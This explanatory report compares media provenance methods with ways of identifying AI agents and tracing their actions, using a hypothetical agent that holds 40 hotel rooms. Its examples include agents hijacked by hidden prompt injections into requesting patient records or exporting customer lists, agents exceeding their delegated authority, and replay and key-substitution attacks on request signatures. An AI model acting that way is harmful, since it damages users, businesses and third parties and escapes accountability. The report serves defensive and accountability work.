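# Lessons from media provenance for identifying and tracing AI agents

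## Media provenance, AI agents and the question of who did what

Content provenance is the record of where an image, recording or document came from and how it has changed since. Since about 2019, technology companies, news organisations and standards bodies have built ways to attach that record to files, largely so that people can tell real photographs and recordings from AI-generated ones. AI agents pose a related problem about actions. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as sending requests, messages or payments, with little step-by-step human direction. When an agent books a table or writes to a stranger, the person on the other end often cannot tell that software acted, whose software it was, or who is responsible for the result. The media effort is an obvious precedent to learn from, and it began several years earlier.

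### How the media effort arose

It grew out of worry about deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings that pass for real ones, often of real people. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, the company built its first prototype for authenticating media in 2019. Adobe then led the Content Authenticity Initiative, set up to let creators claim authorship of their work, while Microsoft and the BBC led a parallel project, Project Origin, which focused on news. In February 2021 Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) to write a single open standard for both. Microsoft's Eric Horvitz spoke of online deception "supercharged by advances in AI" in the founding announcement from C2PA (2021), more than a year before AI image generators reached a mass public.

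In July 2023 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection made voluntary commitments to the US government (PBS, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would add provenance data, watermarks or both to AI-generated audio and visual content, and would offer tools to check whether a given item came from their own systems. The provenance data or watermark was to identify the service or model, but it "need not include any identifying user information".

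In February 2024, Meta, OpenAI and Google announced plans to label AI-generated content using C2PA's standards, according to Digiday's *Tech companies make more commitments to address AI-generated election misinformation*. A week later, an accord on deceptive AI content in elections was presented at the Munich Security Conference. It now has the support of 27 companies, according to the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*. The signatories listed metadata, watermarking and classifiers as tools, but conceded that "no individual solution or combination of solutions" could fully deal with the risk (AI Elections Accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, 2024).

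Labelling has since gone from a pledge to a legal requirement in the European Union. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI labels become compulsory on authentic-looking content under EU rules* that from 2 August 2026, companies that make or use AI were legally required to label content that looks authentic but is not. The coalition has also grown. Microsoft says the wider community supporting the coalition's standard has more than 6,000 members and affiliates.

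### Declare, hide, detect

The most direct strategy is to declare the origin. C2PA does this with the Content Credential, a record of a file's history that carries a digital signature (a value made with a private key, which anyone holding the matching public key can check). A checker can see who signed the record and, as C2PA (2025) explains, confirm that it is well formed and unaltered, that it belongs to the file, and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers. None of this shows that the record is true, so the checker must still decide whether to believe the signer. The scheme is also voluntary, and metadata is easily stripped from a file.

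That last weakness is the reason for watermarking, which hides a signal in the content itself that a matching detector can read. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the usual forms: a slight bias in word choice for text, a subtle pattern over the pixels of an image, and a pattern in the waveform of a recording. Google watermarks all its AI-generated imagery, according to *SynthID-Image* (2025). Detection is statistical. The detector described in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) returns a p-value, the probability of seeing content like this if it had no watermark, so a very small value is strong evidence of a watermark.

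After-the-fact detectors look for imperfections that AI generation leaves behind. They can run on files that have no metadata or watermark, but their success rate is limited. Google's engineers point out in *SynthID-Image* that even a reliable detector would not necessarily establish provenance. Someone who knows that a picture is synthetic may still not know which company's system produced it.

The strategies differ in whose cooperation they need. A declaration needs a willing maker, and every platform and editor that handles the file must leave the record in place. A watermark needs only the maker's cooperation, provided it survives users and distributors who may try to remove it. Detection needs nobody's cooperation, but the people who build detectors must keep up with companies whose generators keep improving. The terms also overlap in law, since California's bill S 942 defines content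 provenance to include both data embedded in the content and data in its metadata. *AI Watermarking* (2026) adopts that definition. Microsoft also evaluated another strategy, fingerprinting, which matches a file against stored digests of known files, and found it useful for manual forensics but not for high-confidence validation.

### What an agent is, and who stands behind one

Definitions of "agent" vary, so Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) set a working test for *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. To be included, a product had to do most of a task without continuous human input, pursue a broad goal through at least three tool calls (uses of other software) of its own, be able to change things in its environment rather than only converse, and cope with vague instructions. They documented 30 widely used products as of 31 December 2025: 12 chat applications, 5 products that worked mainly through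 a browser or a device's screen, and 13 platforms for automating business tasks.

Trading bots and ad-buying platforms acted without a human at the keyboard long before language models. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, a white paper that Microsoft helped to fund, Tang and Saadé (2026) distinguish AI agents from these older systems, whose possible actions an observer could mostly list in advance. An AI agent works out its steps as it goes, so the human who set the goal may never have thought of the particular action that causes trouble.

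Up to three parties are behind that action. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for. The operator deploys and runs the agent and holds the account with the model's vendor. The vendor hosts the model that the agent calls and keeps logs of those calls. Tang and Saadé call the operator a "deployer" and define a user as anyone who interacts with the system without controlling its configuration. The receiving service is the website, business or person that the action reaches.

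One company can hold several of these roles, or they can be split between companies. OpenAI runs both ChatGPT Agent and the model underneath it. HubSpot sells a tool that businesses use to build their own agents on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot runs the platform while its customer writes the configuration. Staufer and colleagues observe that in these arrangements neither the platform nor the business can fully see or control what the other contributed.

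The receiving service gets much less information than this. A website receives a network address, which often leads only to a company that rents out servers. It also receives a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software but that the software's maker can set to anything. The only information it receives about the user is whatever the agent types into a form. By default, it receives nothing about the vendor, because calls to the model pass between the operator and the vendor without going through the website.

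Staufer and colleagues found that the companies behind 7 of the 30 agents had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges, which websites can use to check a visitor. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Another six agents looked like ordinary people because they used Chrome-like user-agent strings and residential or local IP addresses. For 21 of the 30, the researchers found no documented practice of disclosing by default that an AI was acting. The missing documentation doesn't prove that these agents conceal what they are, but website owners still can't count on them to disclose it.

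### Forty rooms at a small hotel

In a hypothetical case, a traveller tells an agent to find a cheap room in a certain town for Saturday night. A travel start-up runs the agent on servers rented from a cloud provider, and the agent calls an AI company's model to work out each step. One small hotel in the town lets visitors to its website hold a room for 24 hours without paying or giving a name. Prices may change, so the agent holds 40 rooms there while it continues to compare options. By evening the hotel appears full and the receptionist is turning people away. The only useful information in the hotel's server log is that 40 requests came from the cloud provider's addresses.

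Nobody here set out to do harm, and the agent did not impersonate anyone. The owner wants to "identify the agent", which combines four questions.

*Is this an agent?* The holds could have come from a conventional script or from a person with many browser tabs open. Data-centre addresses suggest software, but people using company networks or privacy services can have them too. Tang and Saadé think most users, and even administrators, may not know whether a human, an agent or both performed a given action.

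The 40 holds could come from one agent, which would be a nuisance, or from 40 agents each working for a different traveller, which would mean very good business for a Saturday. The log is consistent with either, because one cloud provider's addresses can serve any number of agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes more generally that such addresses could help to attribute an incident but may not reliably identify an agent instance. An agent identifier, a persistent and checkable reference, could distinguish these cases, but somebody first has to decide what it refers to. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, distinguish the trained model from the configured agent and from the running process, and note that one configuration may run as thousands of processes at once.

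*For whom does it act?* According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a business that accepts a customer's unregistered agent does not know who the customer is, whether the customer authorised the agent, how far any authority extends, or whether today's agent is the one the customer configured. The hotel is in this position. Even if it found the traveller, it would still have to ask whether "find me a cheap room" included permission to hold 40 of them. The answer lies in the delegation chain, the sequence of grants of authority from the user to the agent and on to any further agents.

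*Who answers for it?* Accountability means that it is settled who must explain, stop, repair or pay for an action. The candidates Tang and Saadé name include the developer, the platform that hosted the agent, the organisation that deployed it, the principal it acted for, and any adversary who manipulated it. In the hotel case, the traveller wanted one room and may never hear about the other 39. Either the start-up or the hotel could have capped the number of holds.

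Other writers make similar distinctions. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) distinguishes "thin" identity, which ties an AI's action to a human principal, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, lists identification, authorization, auditing and non-repudiation as separate topics in its request for comments on agent identity. Non-repudiation means that a party cannot later credibly deny what it did. According to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), investigators of a harmful action need to determine which system was responsible and under whose authority it was acting.

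Answering one of the questions does not answer the rest. The 2023 White House pledges called for a mark that identified the service or model but not necessarily the user. A viewer can learn from such a mark that AI made a picture and whose AI it was, which is often enough for a picture. But a hotel owner who knows only that an agent running on a certain company's model placed the holds still does not know whom to call. Conversely, an owner with a name and a card number has somebody to call but may never learn that software made the booking.

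### The file stays and the action does not

The main doubt about applying lessons from media to agents is that the evidence differs. A file persists, and anyone with a copy can examine it later, whereas an agent's action is over at once and the evidence of it is split among parties.

A journalist with a suspicious photograph can read its Content Credential, if it has one, and run any publicly available watermark detectors. The journalist can also try again in two years, when better detectors exist. None of this requires the maker's permission. C2PA planned for late checks, so a credential with a trusted time-stamp can stay valid after the signer's certificate has expired.

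Each hold at the hotel took a fraction of a second. By the next morning, only partial records remain, if the parties kept them.

| Party | What it may still hold |
|---|---|
| Hotel | Times and network addresses of the 40 requests, perhaps user-agent strings |
| Cloud provider | Which customer was renting those addresses at the time |
| Travel start-up (operator) | The agent's configuration, records of its run, the traveller's account |
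| AI company (vendor) | Logs of model calls made under the start-up's account |
| Traveller (user) | The original instruction |

To trace the hotel's log to the traveller, someone has to persuade the cloud provider and then the start-up to open their records. Both have customers to protect and may delete old logs on a schedule. The agent itself may no longer exist. Arbel and colleagues open with a fictional case, set in 2030, in which a household's AI assistant sends out a swarm of small agents to improve the internet connection. Three months later, the FBI visits the household about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. The agents that probed nearby access points no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that authorised a routing under the name of a particular build of Claude.

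The contrast is less clear than it looks, though. A photograph may lose the metadata that records its history and still circulate. Many agent actions leave behind a file, such as an email, a piece of code or an uploaded picture, which investigators can study like any other. Unlike the viewer of a photograph, the hotel also took part in the event as it happened, so its website could have required a name, a deposit or a signed credential before accepting a second hold.

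## What a digital signature proves about a file and about an agent's request

If the hotel required a signed credential before accepting a second hold, the agent would need a way to produce one. Methods for signing pictures and web requests already exist, and both use the same operation. Software runs the data through a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string that changes completely if even one byte of the data changes. The software then signs that string with a private key, which only the signer should have.

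The mathematics of digital signatures is reliable. Signed files and signed agent requests differ in how much of the data the signature covers and in how a stranger finds out whose key was used to sign.

### A signed photograph of a hotel room

Suppose the hotel's owner photographs a room with a camera that supports Content Credentials. The camera's software first writes assertions, which are statements about the picture. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), these can cover how the file was created, later edits, the capture device and other metadata. The signer may write an assertion itself or gather it from elsewhere while building the record.

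One assertion holds a hash of the picture. C2PA calls this assertion the hard binding because it ties the record to the exact bytes of the file. Every standard record must contain exactly one. The record usually sits inside the picture file, so the hash has to skip the bytes that the record occupies. The hash won't match if somebody crops the photo without updating the record or copies the record into a different picture.

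The software then builds the claim, which refers to each assertion and includes its hash, and signs the claim with the signer's private key. A single signature can therefore protect the whole record, because altering an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the claim. C2PA calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest. A file can carry several manifests, and people usually use "Content Credential" to mean the store that holds them.

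A signature from an unknown key is of little use to a stranger, since anyone can generate a pair of keys in a second. The signer therefore attaches a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority states that the public key belongs to a named organisation or product. The authority signs the certificate with its own key. Validators, the programs that check Content Credentials, accept certificates from authorities on a trust list, much as browsers do when they check a website's identity. The certificate usually names the company behind the camera or editing software, rather than the photographer.

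The owner then opens the photo in an editing program and uses an AI tool to put a sea view in the window. The program adds a second manifest. It begins with an "opened" action that points to the original photo as an ingredient (C2PA's word for an earlier file that went into this one) and gives a hash of the ingredient's record. It then lists the AI edit with the time, the software and a source type from a fixed vocabulary. One source type means that a model made the whole picture, and another means that AI altered or added to existing material. The program can also store the owner's prompt as an ingredient.

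Sometimes an ingredient has no record of its own. If the owner had pasted in a sea view from an AI generator that attaches no credentials, the editor could still label that ingredient as AI-generated. C2PA's sample text for this case describes the source type as "declared by the claim signer". The same is true of most of what a Content Credential contains.

A validator recomputes the hashes of the assertions and the picture, checks the claim signature with the public key in the certificate, and tries to trace the certificate to an authority on the trust list. It also looks at the records of the ingredients. It reports these results separately, so a picture can have an intact record even if the certificate can't be traced to a trusted authority. For the hotel's photo, a clean result means that the file has not changed since the editing company's software signed it, and that the signed history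 includes an AI edit.

A signed photo doesn't prove that the hotel has a sea view. The owner could have taped a poster of the Mediterranean to the window and photographed that, without using AI. The camera would sign the picture, and it would pass every check.

### How Web Bot Auth signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a protocol for signing the requests that automated software sends to websites. An HTTP request has a method (GET to read a page, POST to submit something), an address, headers (labelled lines of extra information) and sometimes a body containing the submitted data. In February 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, published a general method for signing HTTP messages as RFC 9421. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, calls the protocol a "thin profile" on top of RFC 9421, meaning a set of narrower rules for one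 purpose.

RFC 9421 lets the signer choose which parts of a message to sign. A camera can hash nearly a whole file, but the servers between an agent and a website routinely rewrite parts of a request, so a signature over the whole request would often fail when the website checked it. The signer builds a short text from the chosen parts and signs that text. The website then rebuilds the same text from the request it receives and checks the signature against it.

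The current rules for agents are those of Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft from engineers at Cloudflare and Google. Each signed request carries three headers:

- `Signature` contains the signature itself.
- `Signature-Input` lists the parts of the request that the signature covers, along with settings such as its expiry time.
- `Signature-Agent` gives the web address where the website can find the public key.

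The signature must cover either the website's name or the page's full address, so that nobody can reuse it at another site. It must also cover the `Signature-Agent` entry. Its settings must include a creation time, an expiry time, a key identifier, and a tag that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth. The key identifier is a hash of the key, so operators cannot pick it freely.

Signing everything else is optional, including the method, the path to the page and the body. To protect the body, the agent has to add a `Content-Digest` header containing a hash of the body, and sign that header. Meunier and Major decided against requiring this because most automated traffic only reads pages. A compulsory hash would also force agents to hold each body in memory when they could otherwise send it piece by piece.

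The operator publishes its public keys in a small file called a key directory, normally at a fixed path on its own domain. The website fetches the directory over an encrypted connection when it first sees a request from that operator and keeps a copy for later. The two sides need no earlier contact, so this works even for a small hotel that has never heard of the travel start-up. Operators also don't need to arrange a separate password with every website.

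### Checking a signed hold

At 10:00 UTC on Friday 4 December 2026, the start-up's agent asks the hotel to hold a double room for the following night. Here is the request, with shortened values and extra line breaks:

```
POST /holds HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Content-Digest: sha-256=:Vd9k...:
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
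    created=1796378400;expires=1796378460;
    keyid="p7Qe...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mX4c...:

{"room": "double", "night": "2026-12-05"}
```

The long numbers count seconds since the start of 1970, and they make the signature valid for one minute. The hotel's server checks the request as follows.

1. It finds the `web-bot-auth` tag and compares the two times with its own clock. At 10:00:02 the signature is still fresh.
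2. It fetches the key directory from `travel.example`, unless it already has a recent copy, and looks for a key that matches `keyid`.
3. It assembles the signed text from the request that actually arrived:

```
"@method": POST
"@authority": hotel.example
"@path": /holds
"content-digest": sha-256=:Vd9k...:
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://travel.example"
"@signature-params": (the list and settings from Signature-Input)
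```

4. It uses the public key to check that the signature fits this text.
5. It hashes the body and compares the result with `Content-Digest`. The signature covers only the digest, so a server that skipped this step would accept a body that somebody had changed on the way.

If every step succeeds, the hotel knows that someone holding a key published by `travel.example` signed a request to hold a double room for Saturday. Step 5 fails if somebody changes the night to Sunday, and step 4 fails if somebody forwards the request to another hotel, because that hotel's server puts its own name in the text.

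Sometimes the server can't finish the check, for instance because the start-up's directory is offline. Meunier and Major want websites to record such a request as "unverified" and to distinguish it from a request with a wrong signature. They suggest treating the "unverified" status as one of the signals a site uses to manage bots.

A small hotel is unlikely to run any of this itself. Rijo reports that most deployments check signatures at a proxy, a server that handles traffic before it reaches the website and is often run by a company such as Cloudflare. The hotel then depends on the proxy company's report that the signature was valid.

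The start-up in the example also signs more than the rules require. If it had signed only the minimum (the hotel's name and the address of the start-up's own keys), anyone who got hold of a signed request to read the hotel's price list could attach the same signature to a request to hold a room. The new request would pass the signature check until the signature expired. Encryption hides requests from most outsiders, but not from a dishonest proxy or someone reading a leaked log. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. According to Rijo, Cloudflare suggests about a minute because it does not check whether a signature has been used before.

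Even with the careful version, someone who copied the signed hold could send it 40 times before 10:01, and every copy would pass the checks above. The signer can add a nonce, a number meant to be used once, so that the website can reject repeats. The draft doesn't require a nonce, and the website can only detect repeats if it keeps a record of the nonces it has already seen.

Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, warned the IETF's HTTP group that the mechanism "may be insufficient for the security of the use case". Patton and Jonathan Hoyland proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copied signature would fail on any other connection. The September 2026 draft does not change the encryption layer. This makes the protocol easier to run through proxies, since a proxy opens a new connection to the website behind it, but the protocol must then rely on short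 expiry times and nonces to limit the reuse of copied signatures.

### A long-lived record and a one-minute pass

| | Content Credential | Web Bot Auth |
|---|---|---|
| What the signer covers | The file, through its hash, and every assertion | The website's name and the address of the key, plus whatever else the signer chooses |
| How long the signature matters | For as long as people look at the file | Until it expires, usually within a day |
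| Who vouches for the key | A certificate authority on the trust list | Whoever controls the domain that publishes it |
| How to withdraw a stolen key | The authority revokes the certificate | The operator removes the key from its directory |

A camera maker has to satisfy an outside authority before its signatures count as trusted, while an agent's operator only has to control a domain, which costs a few dollars and can have almost any name. This suits small operators, but the hotel learns little about an operator from its domain name.

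Publishing a public key at an address also does not prove that the publisher controls the key. At a meeting in November 2025, Hoyland pointed out that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The draft addresses several versions of this problem. In one, a website stores every key it has fetched in a single pool. An attacker first gets the site to fetch a key from the attacker's own directory, then signs a request with that key while naming `travel.example` as the source. The site finds the key in the pool, verifies the signature, and wrongly attributes the request to the start-up. The start-up cannot detect this, because nobody contacts its directory. Meunier and Major therefore require websites to look up each key together with the address it came from.

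In practice, large intermediaries add their own check. According to Rijo, Cloudflare requires operators to register a key directory before it counts their traffic as verified. Cloudflare has also published a format for registries, which are lists of directories that a website can choose to rely on. So something like a trust list exists for agents, but each company can keep its own list and set its own terms for inclusion.

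The lifetimes differ because the signatures serve different purposes. A picture may turn up in a news story or a courtroom ten years after somebody signed it. Its certificate and any trusted time-stamp are stored with it. The hotel needs to check the signature on the agent's request at 10:00:02 and may never look at it again.

It might want to, though. Suppose the hotel demands compensation from the start-up in June, and the start-up denies sending the requests. The hotel has saved them with their signatures, but the start-up has since switched to new keys, as operators are supposed to do, and its directory no longer lists the old one. The hotel can produce its saved copy of the directory, but Meunier and Major write that authority over the domain comes from the encrypted connection to the directory, and the hotel cannot show a judge a past connection. A sceptic could say the hotel made up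 the key and signed the requests itself. A proxy company that had fetched the same directory in December could support the hotel's account. An independent time-stamping service could have settled the matter in advance, but Web Bot Auth does not call for one.

Stolen keys are also harder to deal with in Web Bot Auth. When a certificate authority revokes a certificate, validators that check its status can stop trusting it, and time-stamps help them separate older signatures from those made after the theft. Web Bot Auth has no revocation, so the operator can only delete the key from its directory and wait for every website to refresh its copy. The sample directory in the draft lets websites keep their copies for a day. If the hotel fetched the directory at 11:55 and the start-up deleted a stolen key at 12:05, the hotel could keep accepting the thief's requests until 11:55 the next morning.

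Taking the whole directory offline would make things worse, because the draft requires a website that cannot reach a directory to keep the keys it already has. Otherwise, an ordinary outage would cancel every key the operator uses. Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only remedy that works faster than deletion. But short lifetimes help only against someone who has copied a signature, since anyone with the private key can sign a new request every minute.

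### Does a valid signature show who acted?

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these particular bytes. People often read it as proof of who acted, but Meunier and Major state that it "says nothing about who operates the Agent". It also doesn't establish that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request.

The key holder and the actor are often different parties. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which end users direct but whose requests the hosting platform or remote browser service signs. If the travel start-up rented browsers from such a service, the hotel might see only the service's name on all 40 holds. The same name could appear on requests from the service's other customers. Similarly, the signature on the hotel's photo identifies the company behind the editing software, but may not identify the owner who wanted a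 sea view.

More signatures can fill in some of the chain. In an example from Meunier and Major, Alice's agent uses a remote browser to fetch a page. The agent signs the request, and the browser adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's. This is a little like a Content Credential with an ingredient, since the later signer commits to what the earlier one supplied. The website learns that the browser forwarded a request with the agent's signature on it, but not whether Alice's agent authorised the browser to act for it or what Alice wanted.

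The start-up's agent could correctly sign all 40 holds at the hotel, and each signature would pass verification. But the requests don't include the traveller's instruction to find a cheap room, so the hotel can't tell from the signatures whether that instruction covered 40 holds. Nor can it tell whether the holds were for one traveller or 40, because all the signatures point to the same operator.

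A signature does not prove an agent's purpose either. The draft allows an agent to add a header stating its intent and include it in the signature. The hotel would then have firm evidence that the start-up's software described its hold as a genuine booking, but the description could still be false, just as an editing program can sign a record that calls an AI-made picture a photograph. Reyzelman (2026) writes in *Intent, Not Identity* that an identity layer for agents "will tell you who's knocking" but not whether to open the door. Cloudflare makes a related point about its customers' problems, writing that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans."

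Signatures still let the hotel complain to the start-up or limit `travel.example` to two holds at a time. Without them, it knew only which cloud provider's addresses the 40 requests came from. The limit would keep working if the start-up moved to another cloud provider, but it would be a poor policy if the agent really was working for 40 travellers.

A signature also makes a false message harder to disown. If the hotel and the start-up shared a password, either of them could have written a message that carried it. If the message is instead signed with a private key that only the start-up should have, the start-up can't deny sending it without explaining how somebody else used the key. The hotel can rely on this proof in a dispute with the start-up, even if it would struggle to convince an outsider months later.

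One of the protocol's stated aims is to let a website recognise a party it has dealt with before, so an operator whose agents behave well can build a good reputation. An operator with a bad reputation can escape it because, as Meunier and Major acknowledge, it can abandon its address and set up another. They say they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. The hotel can safely give more access to a signer it has known for a year, but if it blocks a signer, the same people may return under a new name that afternoon.

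### From proposal to production

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic Architecture* (Meunier, 2025) was first drafted in April 2025. Meunier (2025) announced the proposal to the IETF's HTTP group on 15 May, the day Cloudflare made it public. Cloudflare began using the signatures in its verified bots programme on 1 July, almost four months before the IETF approved a charter for a working group on the subject.

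At the group's meeting that November, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first, according to the IETF minutes. Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a less demanding approach. With mutual TLS, the visiting software presents its own certificate when it opens the encrypted connection, so it doesn't need to sign each request.

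The working group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, according to the document history in the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). Adoption means that the group has taken on the text as its own work, but the details may still change before it becomes a standard. When the group adopted the draft, the protocol had already been in production for over a year. Google was signing some of its agent's requests, though Rijo reports that Google called this experimental and advised websites to keep address checks as the default. Around 12 October, Meta apparently began signing a small share of its Muse agent's requests without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the news to a security company that saw the signatures in its traffic.

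Delegation remains outside the protocol, and according to the draft, a separate specification is expected to cover it. On 5 November, Cloudflare announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take that work to standards bodies. The coalition aims to let agents prove whom they work for as well as who they are, according to Rijo (2026), in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. Its members had not been named when Rijo wrote about it on 8 November.

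## What an agent identifier identifies

The hotel's owner can use a Web Bot Auth signature to trace a request only as far as `travel.example`. A more specific identifier could let the owner trace it further, but the term "agent identifier" can refer to the AI model, the booking software, one run of that software, the operator's account or the traveller.

### Which questions each identifier answers

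| Identifier for | Is this an agent? | One agent or 40? | For whom? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Probably | No answer | No answer | Leads to a vendor, which may have logs |
| Software product | Yes | No answer | No answer | Leads to the maker |
| Running instance | Yes | Answered | Only if the operator looks it up | Only through the operator's records |
| Operator's account | Not always | No answer | No answer | Gives the owner somebody to call |
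| User | No answer | No answer | Answered | Gives one candidate |

The operator's account doesn't always show that an agent placed the holds, because the start-up's staff may also make bookings through it. The traveller's name doesn't show this either, since the traveller could have placed them by hand. A model identifier is even less specific, because thousands of unrelated businesses may call the same model. Otsuka and colleagues point out that these businesses all share one identity at that level, even if their agents behave differently.

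No single identifier is enough to determine who is responsible for the holds. The start-up is the obvious candidate, but it may be blameless if the traveller told the agent to hold every room in town. To find out, somebody has to link the traveller's instruction to the run that carried it out and to the software version it used. An identifier for the run is a convenient place to attach those links.

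### An ID for each session

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each instance of an AI system. It defines an instance by its user and interaction history, so two people's chat sessions with ChatGPT are separate instances.

They chose instances because two copies of the same product can behave very differently. Users give them different instructions, and an attacker may hijack one copy with instructions hidden on a web page without affecting the others. If that happened to the agent at the hotel, the hotel's owner would want to block that instance and keep taking bookings from the start-up's other customers. Existing identifiers don't allow this. A user account covers everything the user's agents do. An API token, the password-like string that software presents to an online service, usually works at only one service, so revoking an agent's token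 at one hotel does not stop the agent from causing the same trouble at another.

In the proposal, an ID contains an identifier and attributes. The identifier is a unique string, which could have one part for the system and another for the instance. An attribute is any information that may help somebody decide how to deal with the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest starting with the system card (the developer's description of the system and its test results), a database of incidents involving the system, and links to any instances that created this one or that it created. They would attach the user's identity only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent operates critical infrastructure.

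Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number. A tail number identifies one particular plane, and a regulator can use it to find that plane's maintenance and incident history, as well as information about every plane of the same type. The comparison explains why an ID should cover both the individual and its class. But agent IDs also need rules that aviation does not, because an agent instance, unlike a plane, may last only a few minutes and can be duplicated with a click. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that a saved session should keep its ID when the user reopens it. If the user regenerates an answer and continues from there, the new branch should get its own ID with a link to the old one.

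HTTPS certificates, which let a browser check that it has reached the real owner of a domain, are another precedent for agent IDs. No central authority forced websites to adopt them. Browsers began warning users about insecure sites, and the non-profit Let's Encrypt automated the issuing of certificates. Services could encourage agent IDs in a similar way, by admitting agents without one but giving them lower rate limits. HTTPS is a good parallel for adoption, but a certificate only verifies control of the domain, so a fraudulent shop can get one too.

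An ID is useful only if the hotel can tell that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Otherwise an attacker could copy a genuine ID and attach it to a different agent. Chan and colleagues propose binding the ID to what the agent sends, much as C2PA binds a record to a file. They leave aside whether the hotel should trust whoever wrote the ID.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge several limits to IDs. People who run agents on their own computers have no operator to issue an ID. A user can lend an ID to someone else, or buy something for them, as adults sometimes buy alcohol for minors. An ID's attributes may be wrong even if nobody has tampered with them. As of April 2024, for example, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating its system card. An investigator who relies too heavily on IDs could accuse an innocent user whose ID somebody had misused, so Chan and colleagues say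 that IDs should not be the only evidence. In one of their scenarios, which involves an agent that makes scam calls, they admit that police could probably trace the caller through network addresses anyway, so the ID might only save time.

Their recommendation is correspondingly modest. They want limited experiments, mainly where agents move large sums of money or contact people.

### Identifiers for hospitals and banks

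Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) propose a more ambitious version in a report on detecting AI-run cyberattacks, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They recommend that operators of critical infrastructure require an ID from every outside agent that uses their systems. The ID would consist of a persistent identifier for each instance and structured information about the agent. A registry would issue, verify and revoke the IDs.

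In one fictional example, a hospital uses an agent to submit insurance claims. The agent's signed token includes its identifier (Agent85CTQ), the hospital's name, the underlying model, the staff member who delegated the task and the only action the agent may take, which is submitting claims. The insurer checks the token against a registry and gives the agent access. While submitting a claim, the agent also starts requesting the patient's past insurance records. The insurer blocks it, warns other healthcare organisations about Agent85CTQ and calls the hospital, which discovers that a malicious prompt had hijacked the agent.

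The insurer could have stopped those requests with an ordinary access rule that denies old records to software that submits claims. The ID is more useful after the block, because the insurer knows whom to call and other organisations know which agent to look for.

Mittelsteadt and colleagues would introduce agent IDs first in healthcare and finance, because these sectors are adopting agents early and attacks on them can do serious harm. They cite a 2026 study that associated ransomware attacks on hospitals with a 34–38% increase in in-hospital deaths. The sectors are also large enough to influence agent makers, who have little reason to issue IDs that nobody reads. Regulators can also build on existing rules. In the United States, for example, healthcare IT systems must give each user a unique name or number for tracking.

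According to the report, IDs could help defenders recognise more of the legitimate traffic and notice when a known agent behaves oddly. The report does not present them as a way to catch attackers directly, because it predicts that most agents running on an attacker's own models will have no ID. The benefits also depend on which information a hospital or bank can verify. According to Mittelsteadt and colleagues, current methods can establish who issued an ID or operates an agent much better than they can establish the agent's permissions or the code it runs. Companies are also developing incompatible formats, so an insurer might have to support several of them or ignore some agents' IDs.

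### How an agent carries a user's permission

Even if the hotel knows exactly which run of which agent placed the holds, it doesn't know what the traveller allowed that agent to do. The usual way to pass on permission is OAuth, a protocol that lets a user give an application access to a calendar, for example, without sharing a password. The application receives an access token, a string that gives it access only to what the user agreed to.

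Many organisations don't use agent identifiers to tell agents and people apart. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities, while the rest run them on shared keys or on credentials that belong to human staff. *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (Darinor, 2026) gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token. If a web page tricks the agent into exporting a customer list, the logs record the employee as having exported it.

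A remedy has existed since January 2020, when the IETF published a standard for token exchange, RFC 8693. The agent presents its own credential together with the user's token, and an authorization server issues a new token that identifies both of them. The traveller's agent might receive one like this:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.travel.example",
  "aud": "https://hotel.example",
  "sub": "traveller-58c1",
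  "act": {"sub": "booking-agent/run-7730"},
  "scope": "hold-room",
  "max_rooms": 2,
  "exp": 1796407200
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the user, and `act` identifies the agent acting for that user. `iss` identifies the server that issued the token, and `aud` identifies the service that should accept it. The other lines let the agent hold up to two rooms until 18:00 UTC on Friday. The server signs the token, so the agent can't raise its own limit. `max_rooms` is not a standard field, so the start-up and the hotel would have to agree on its meaning. The hotel's software would also have to keep count of the rooms.

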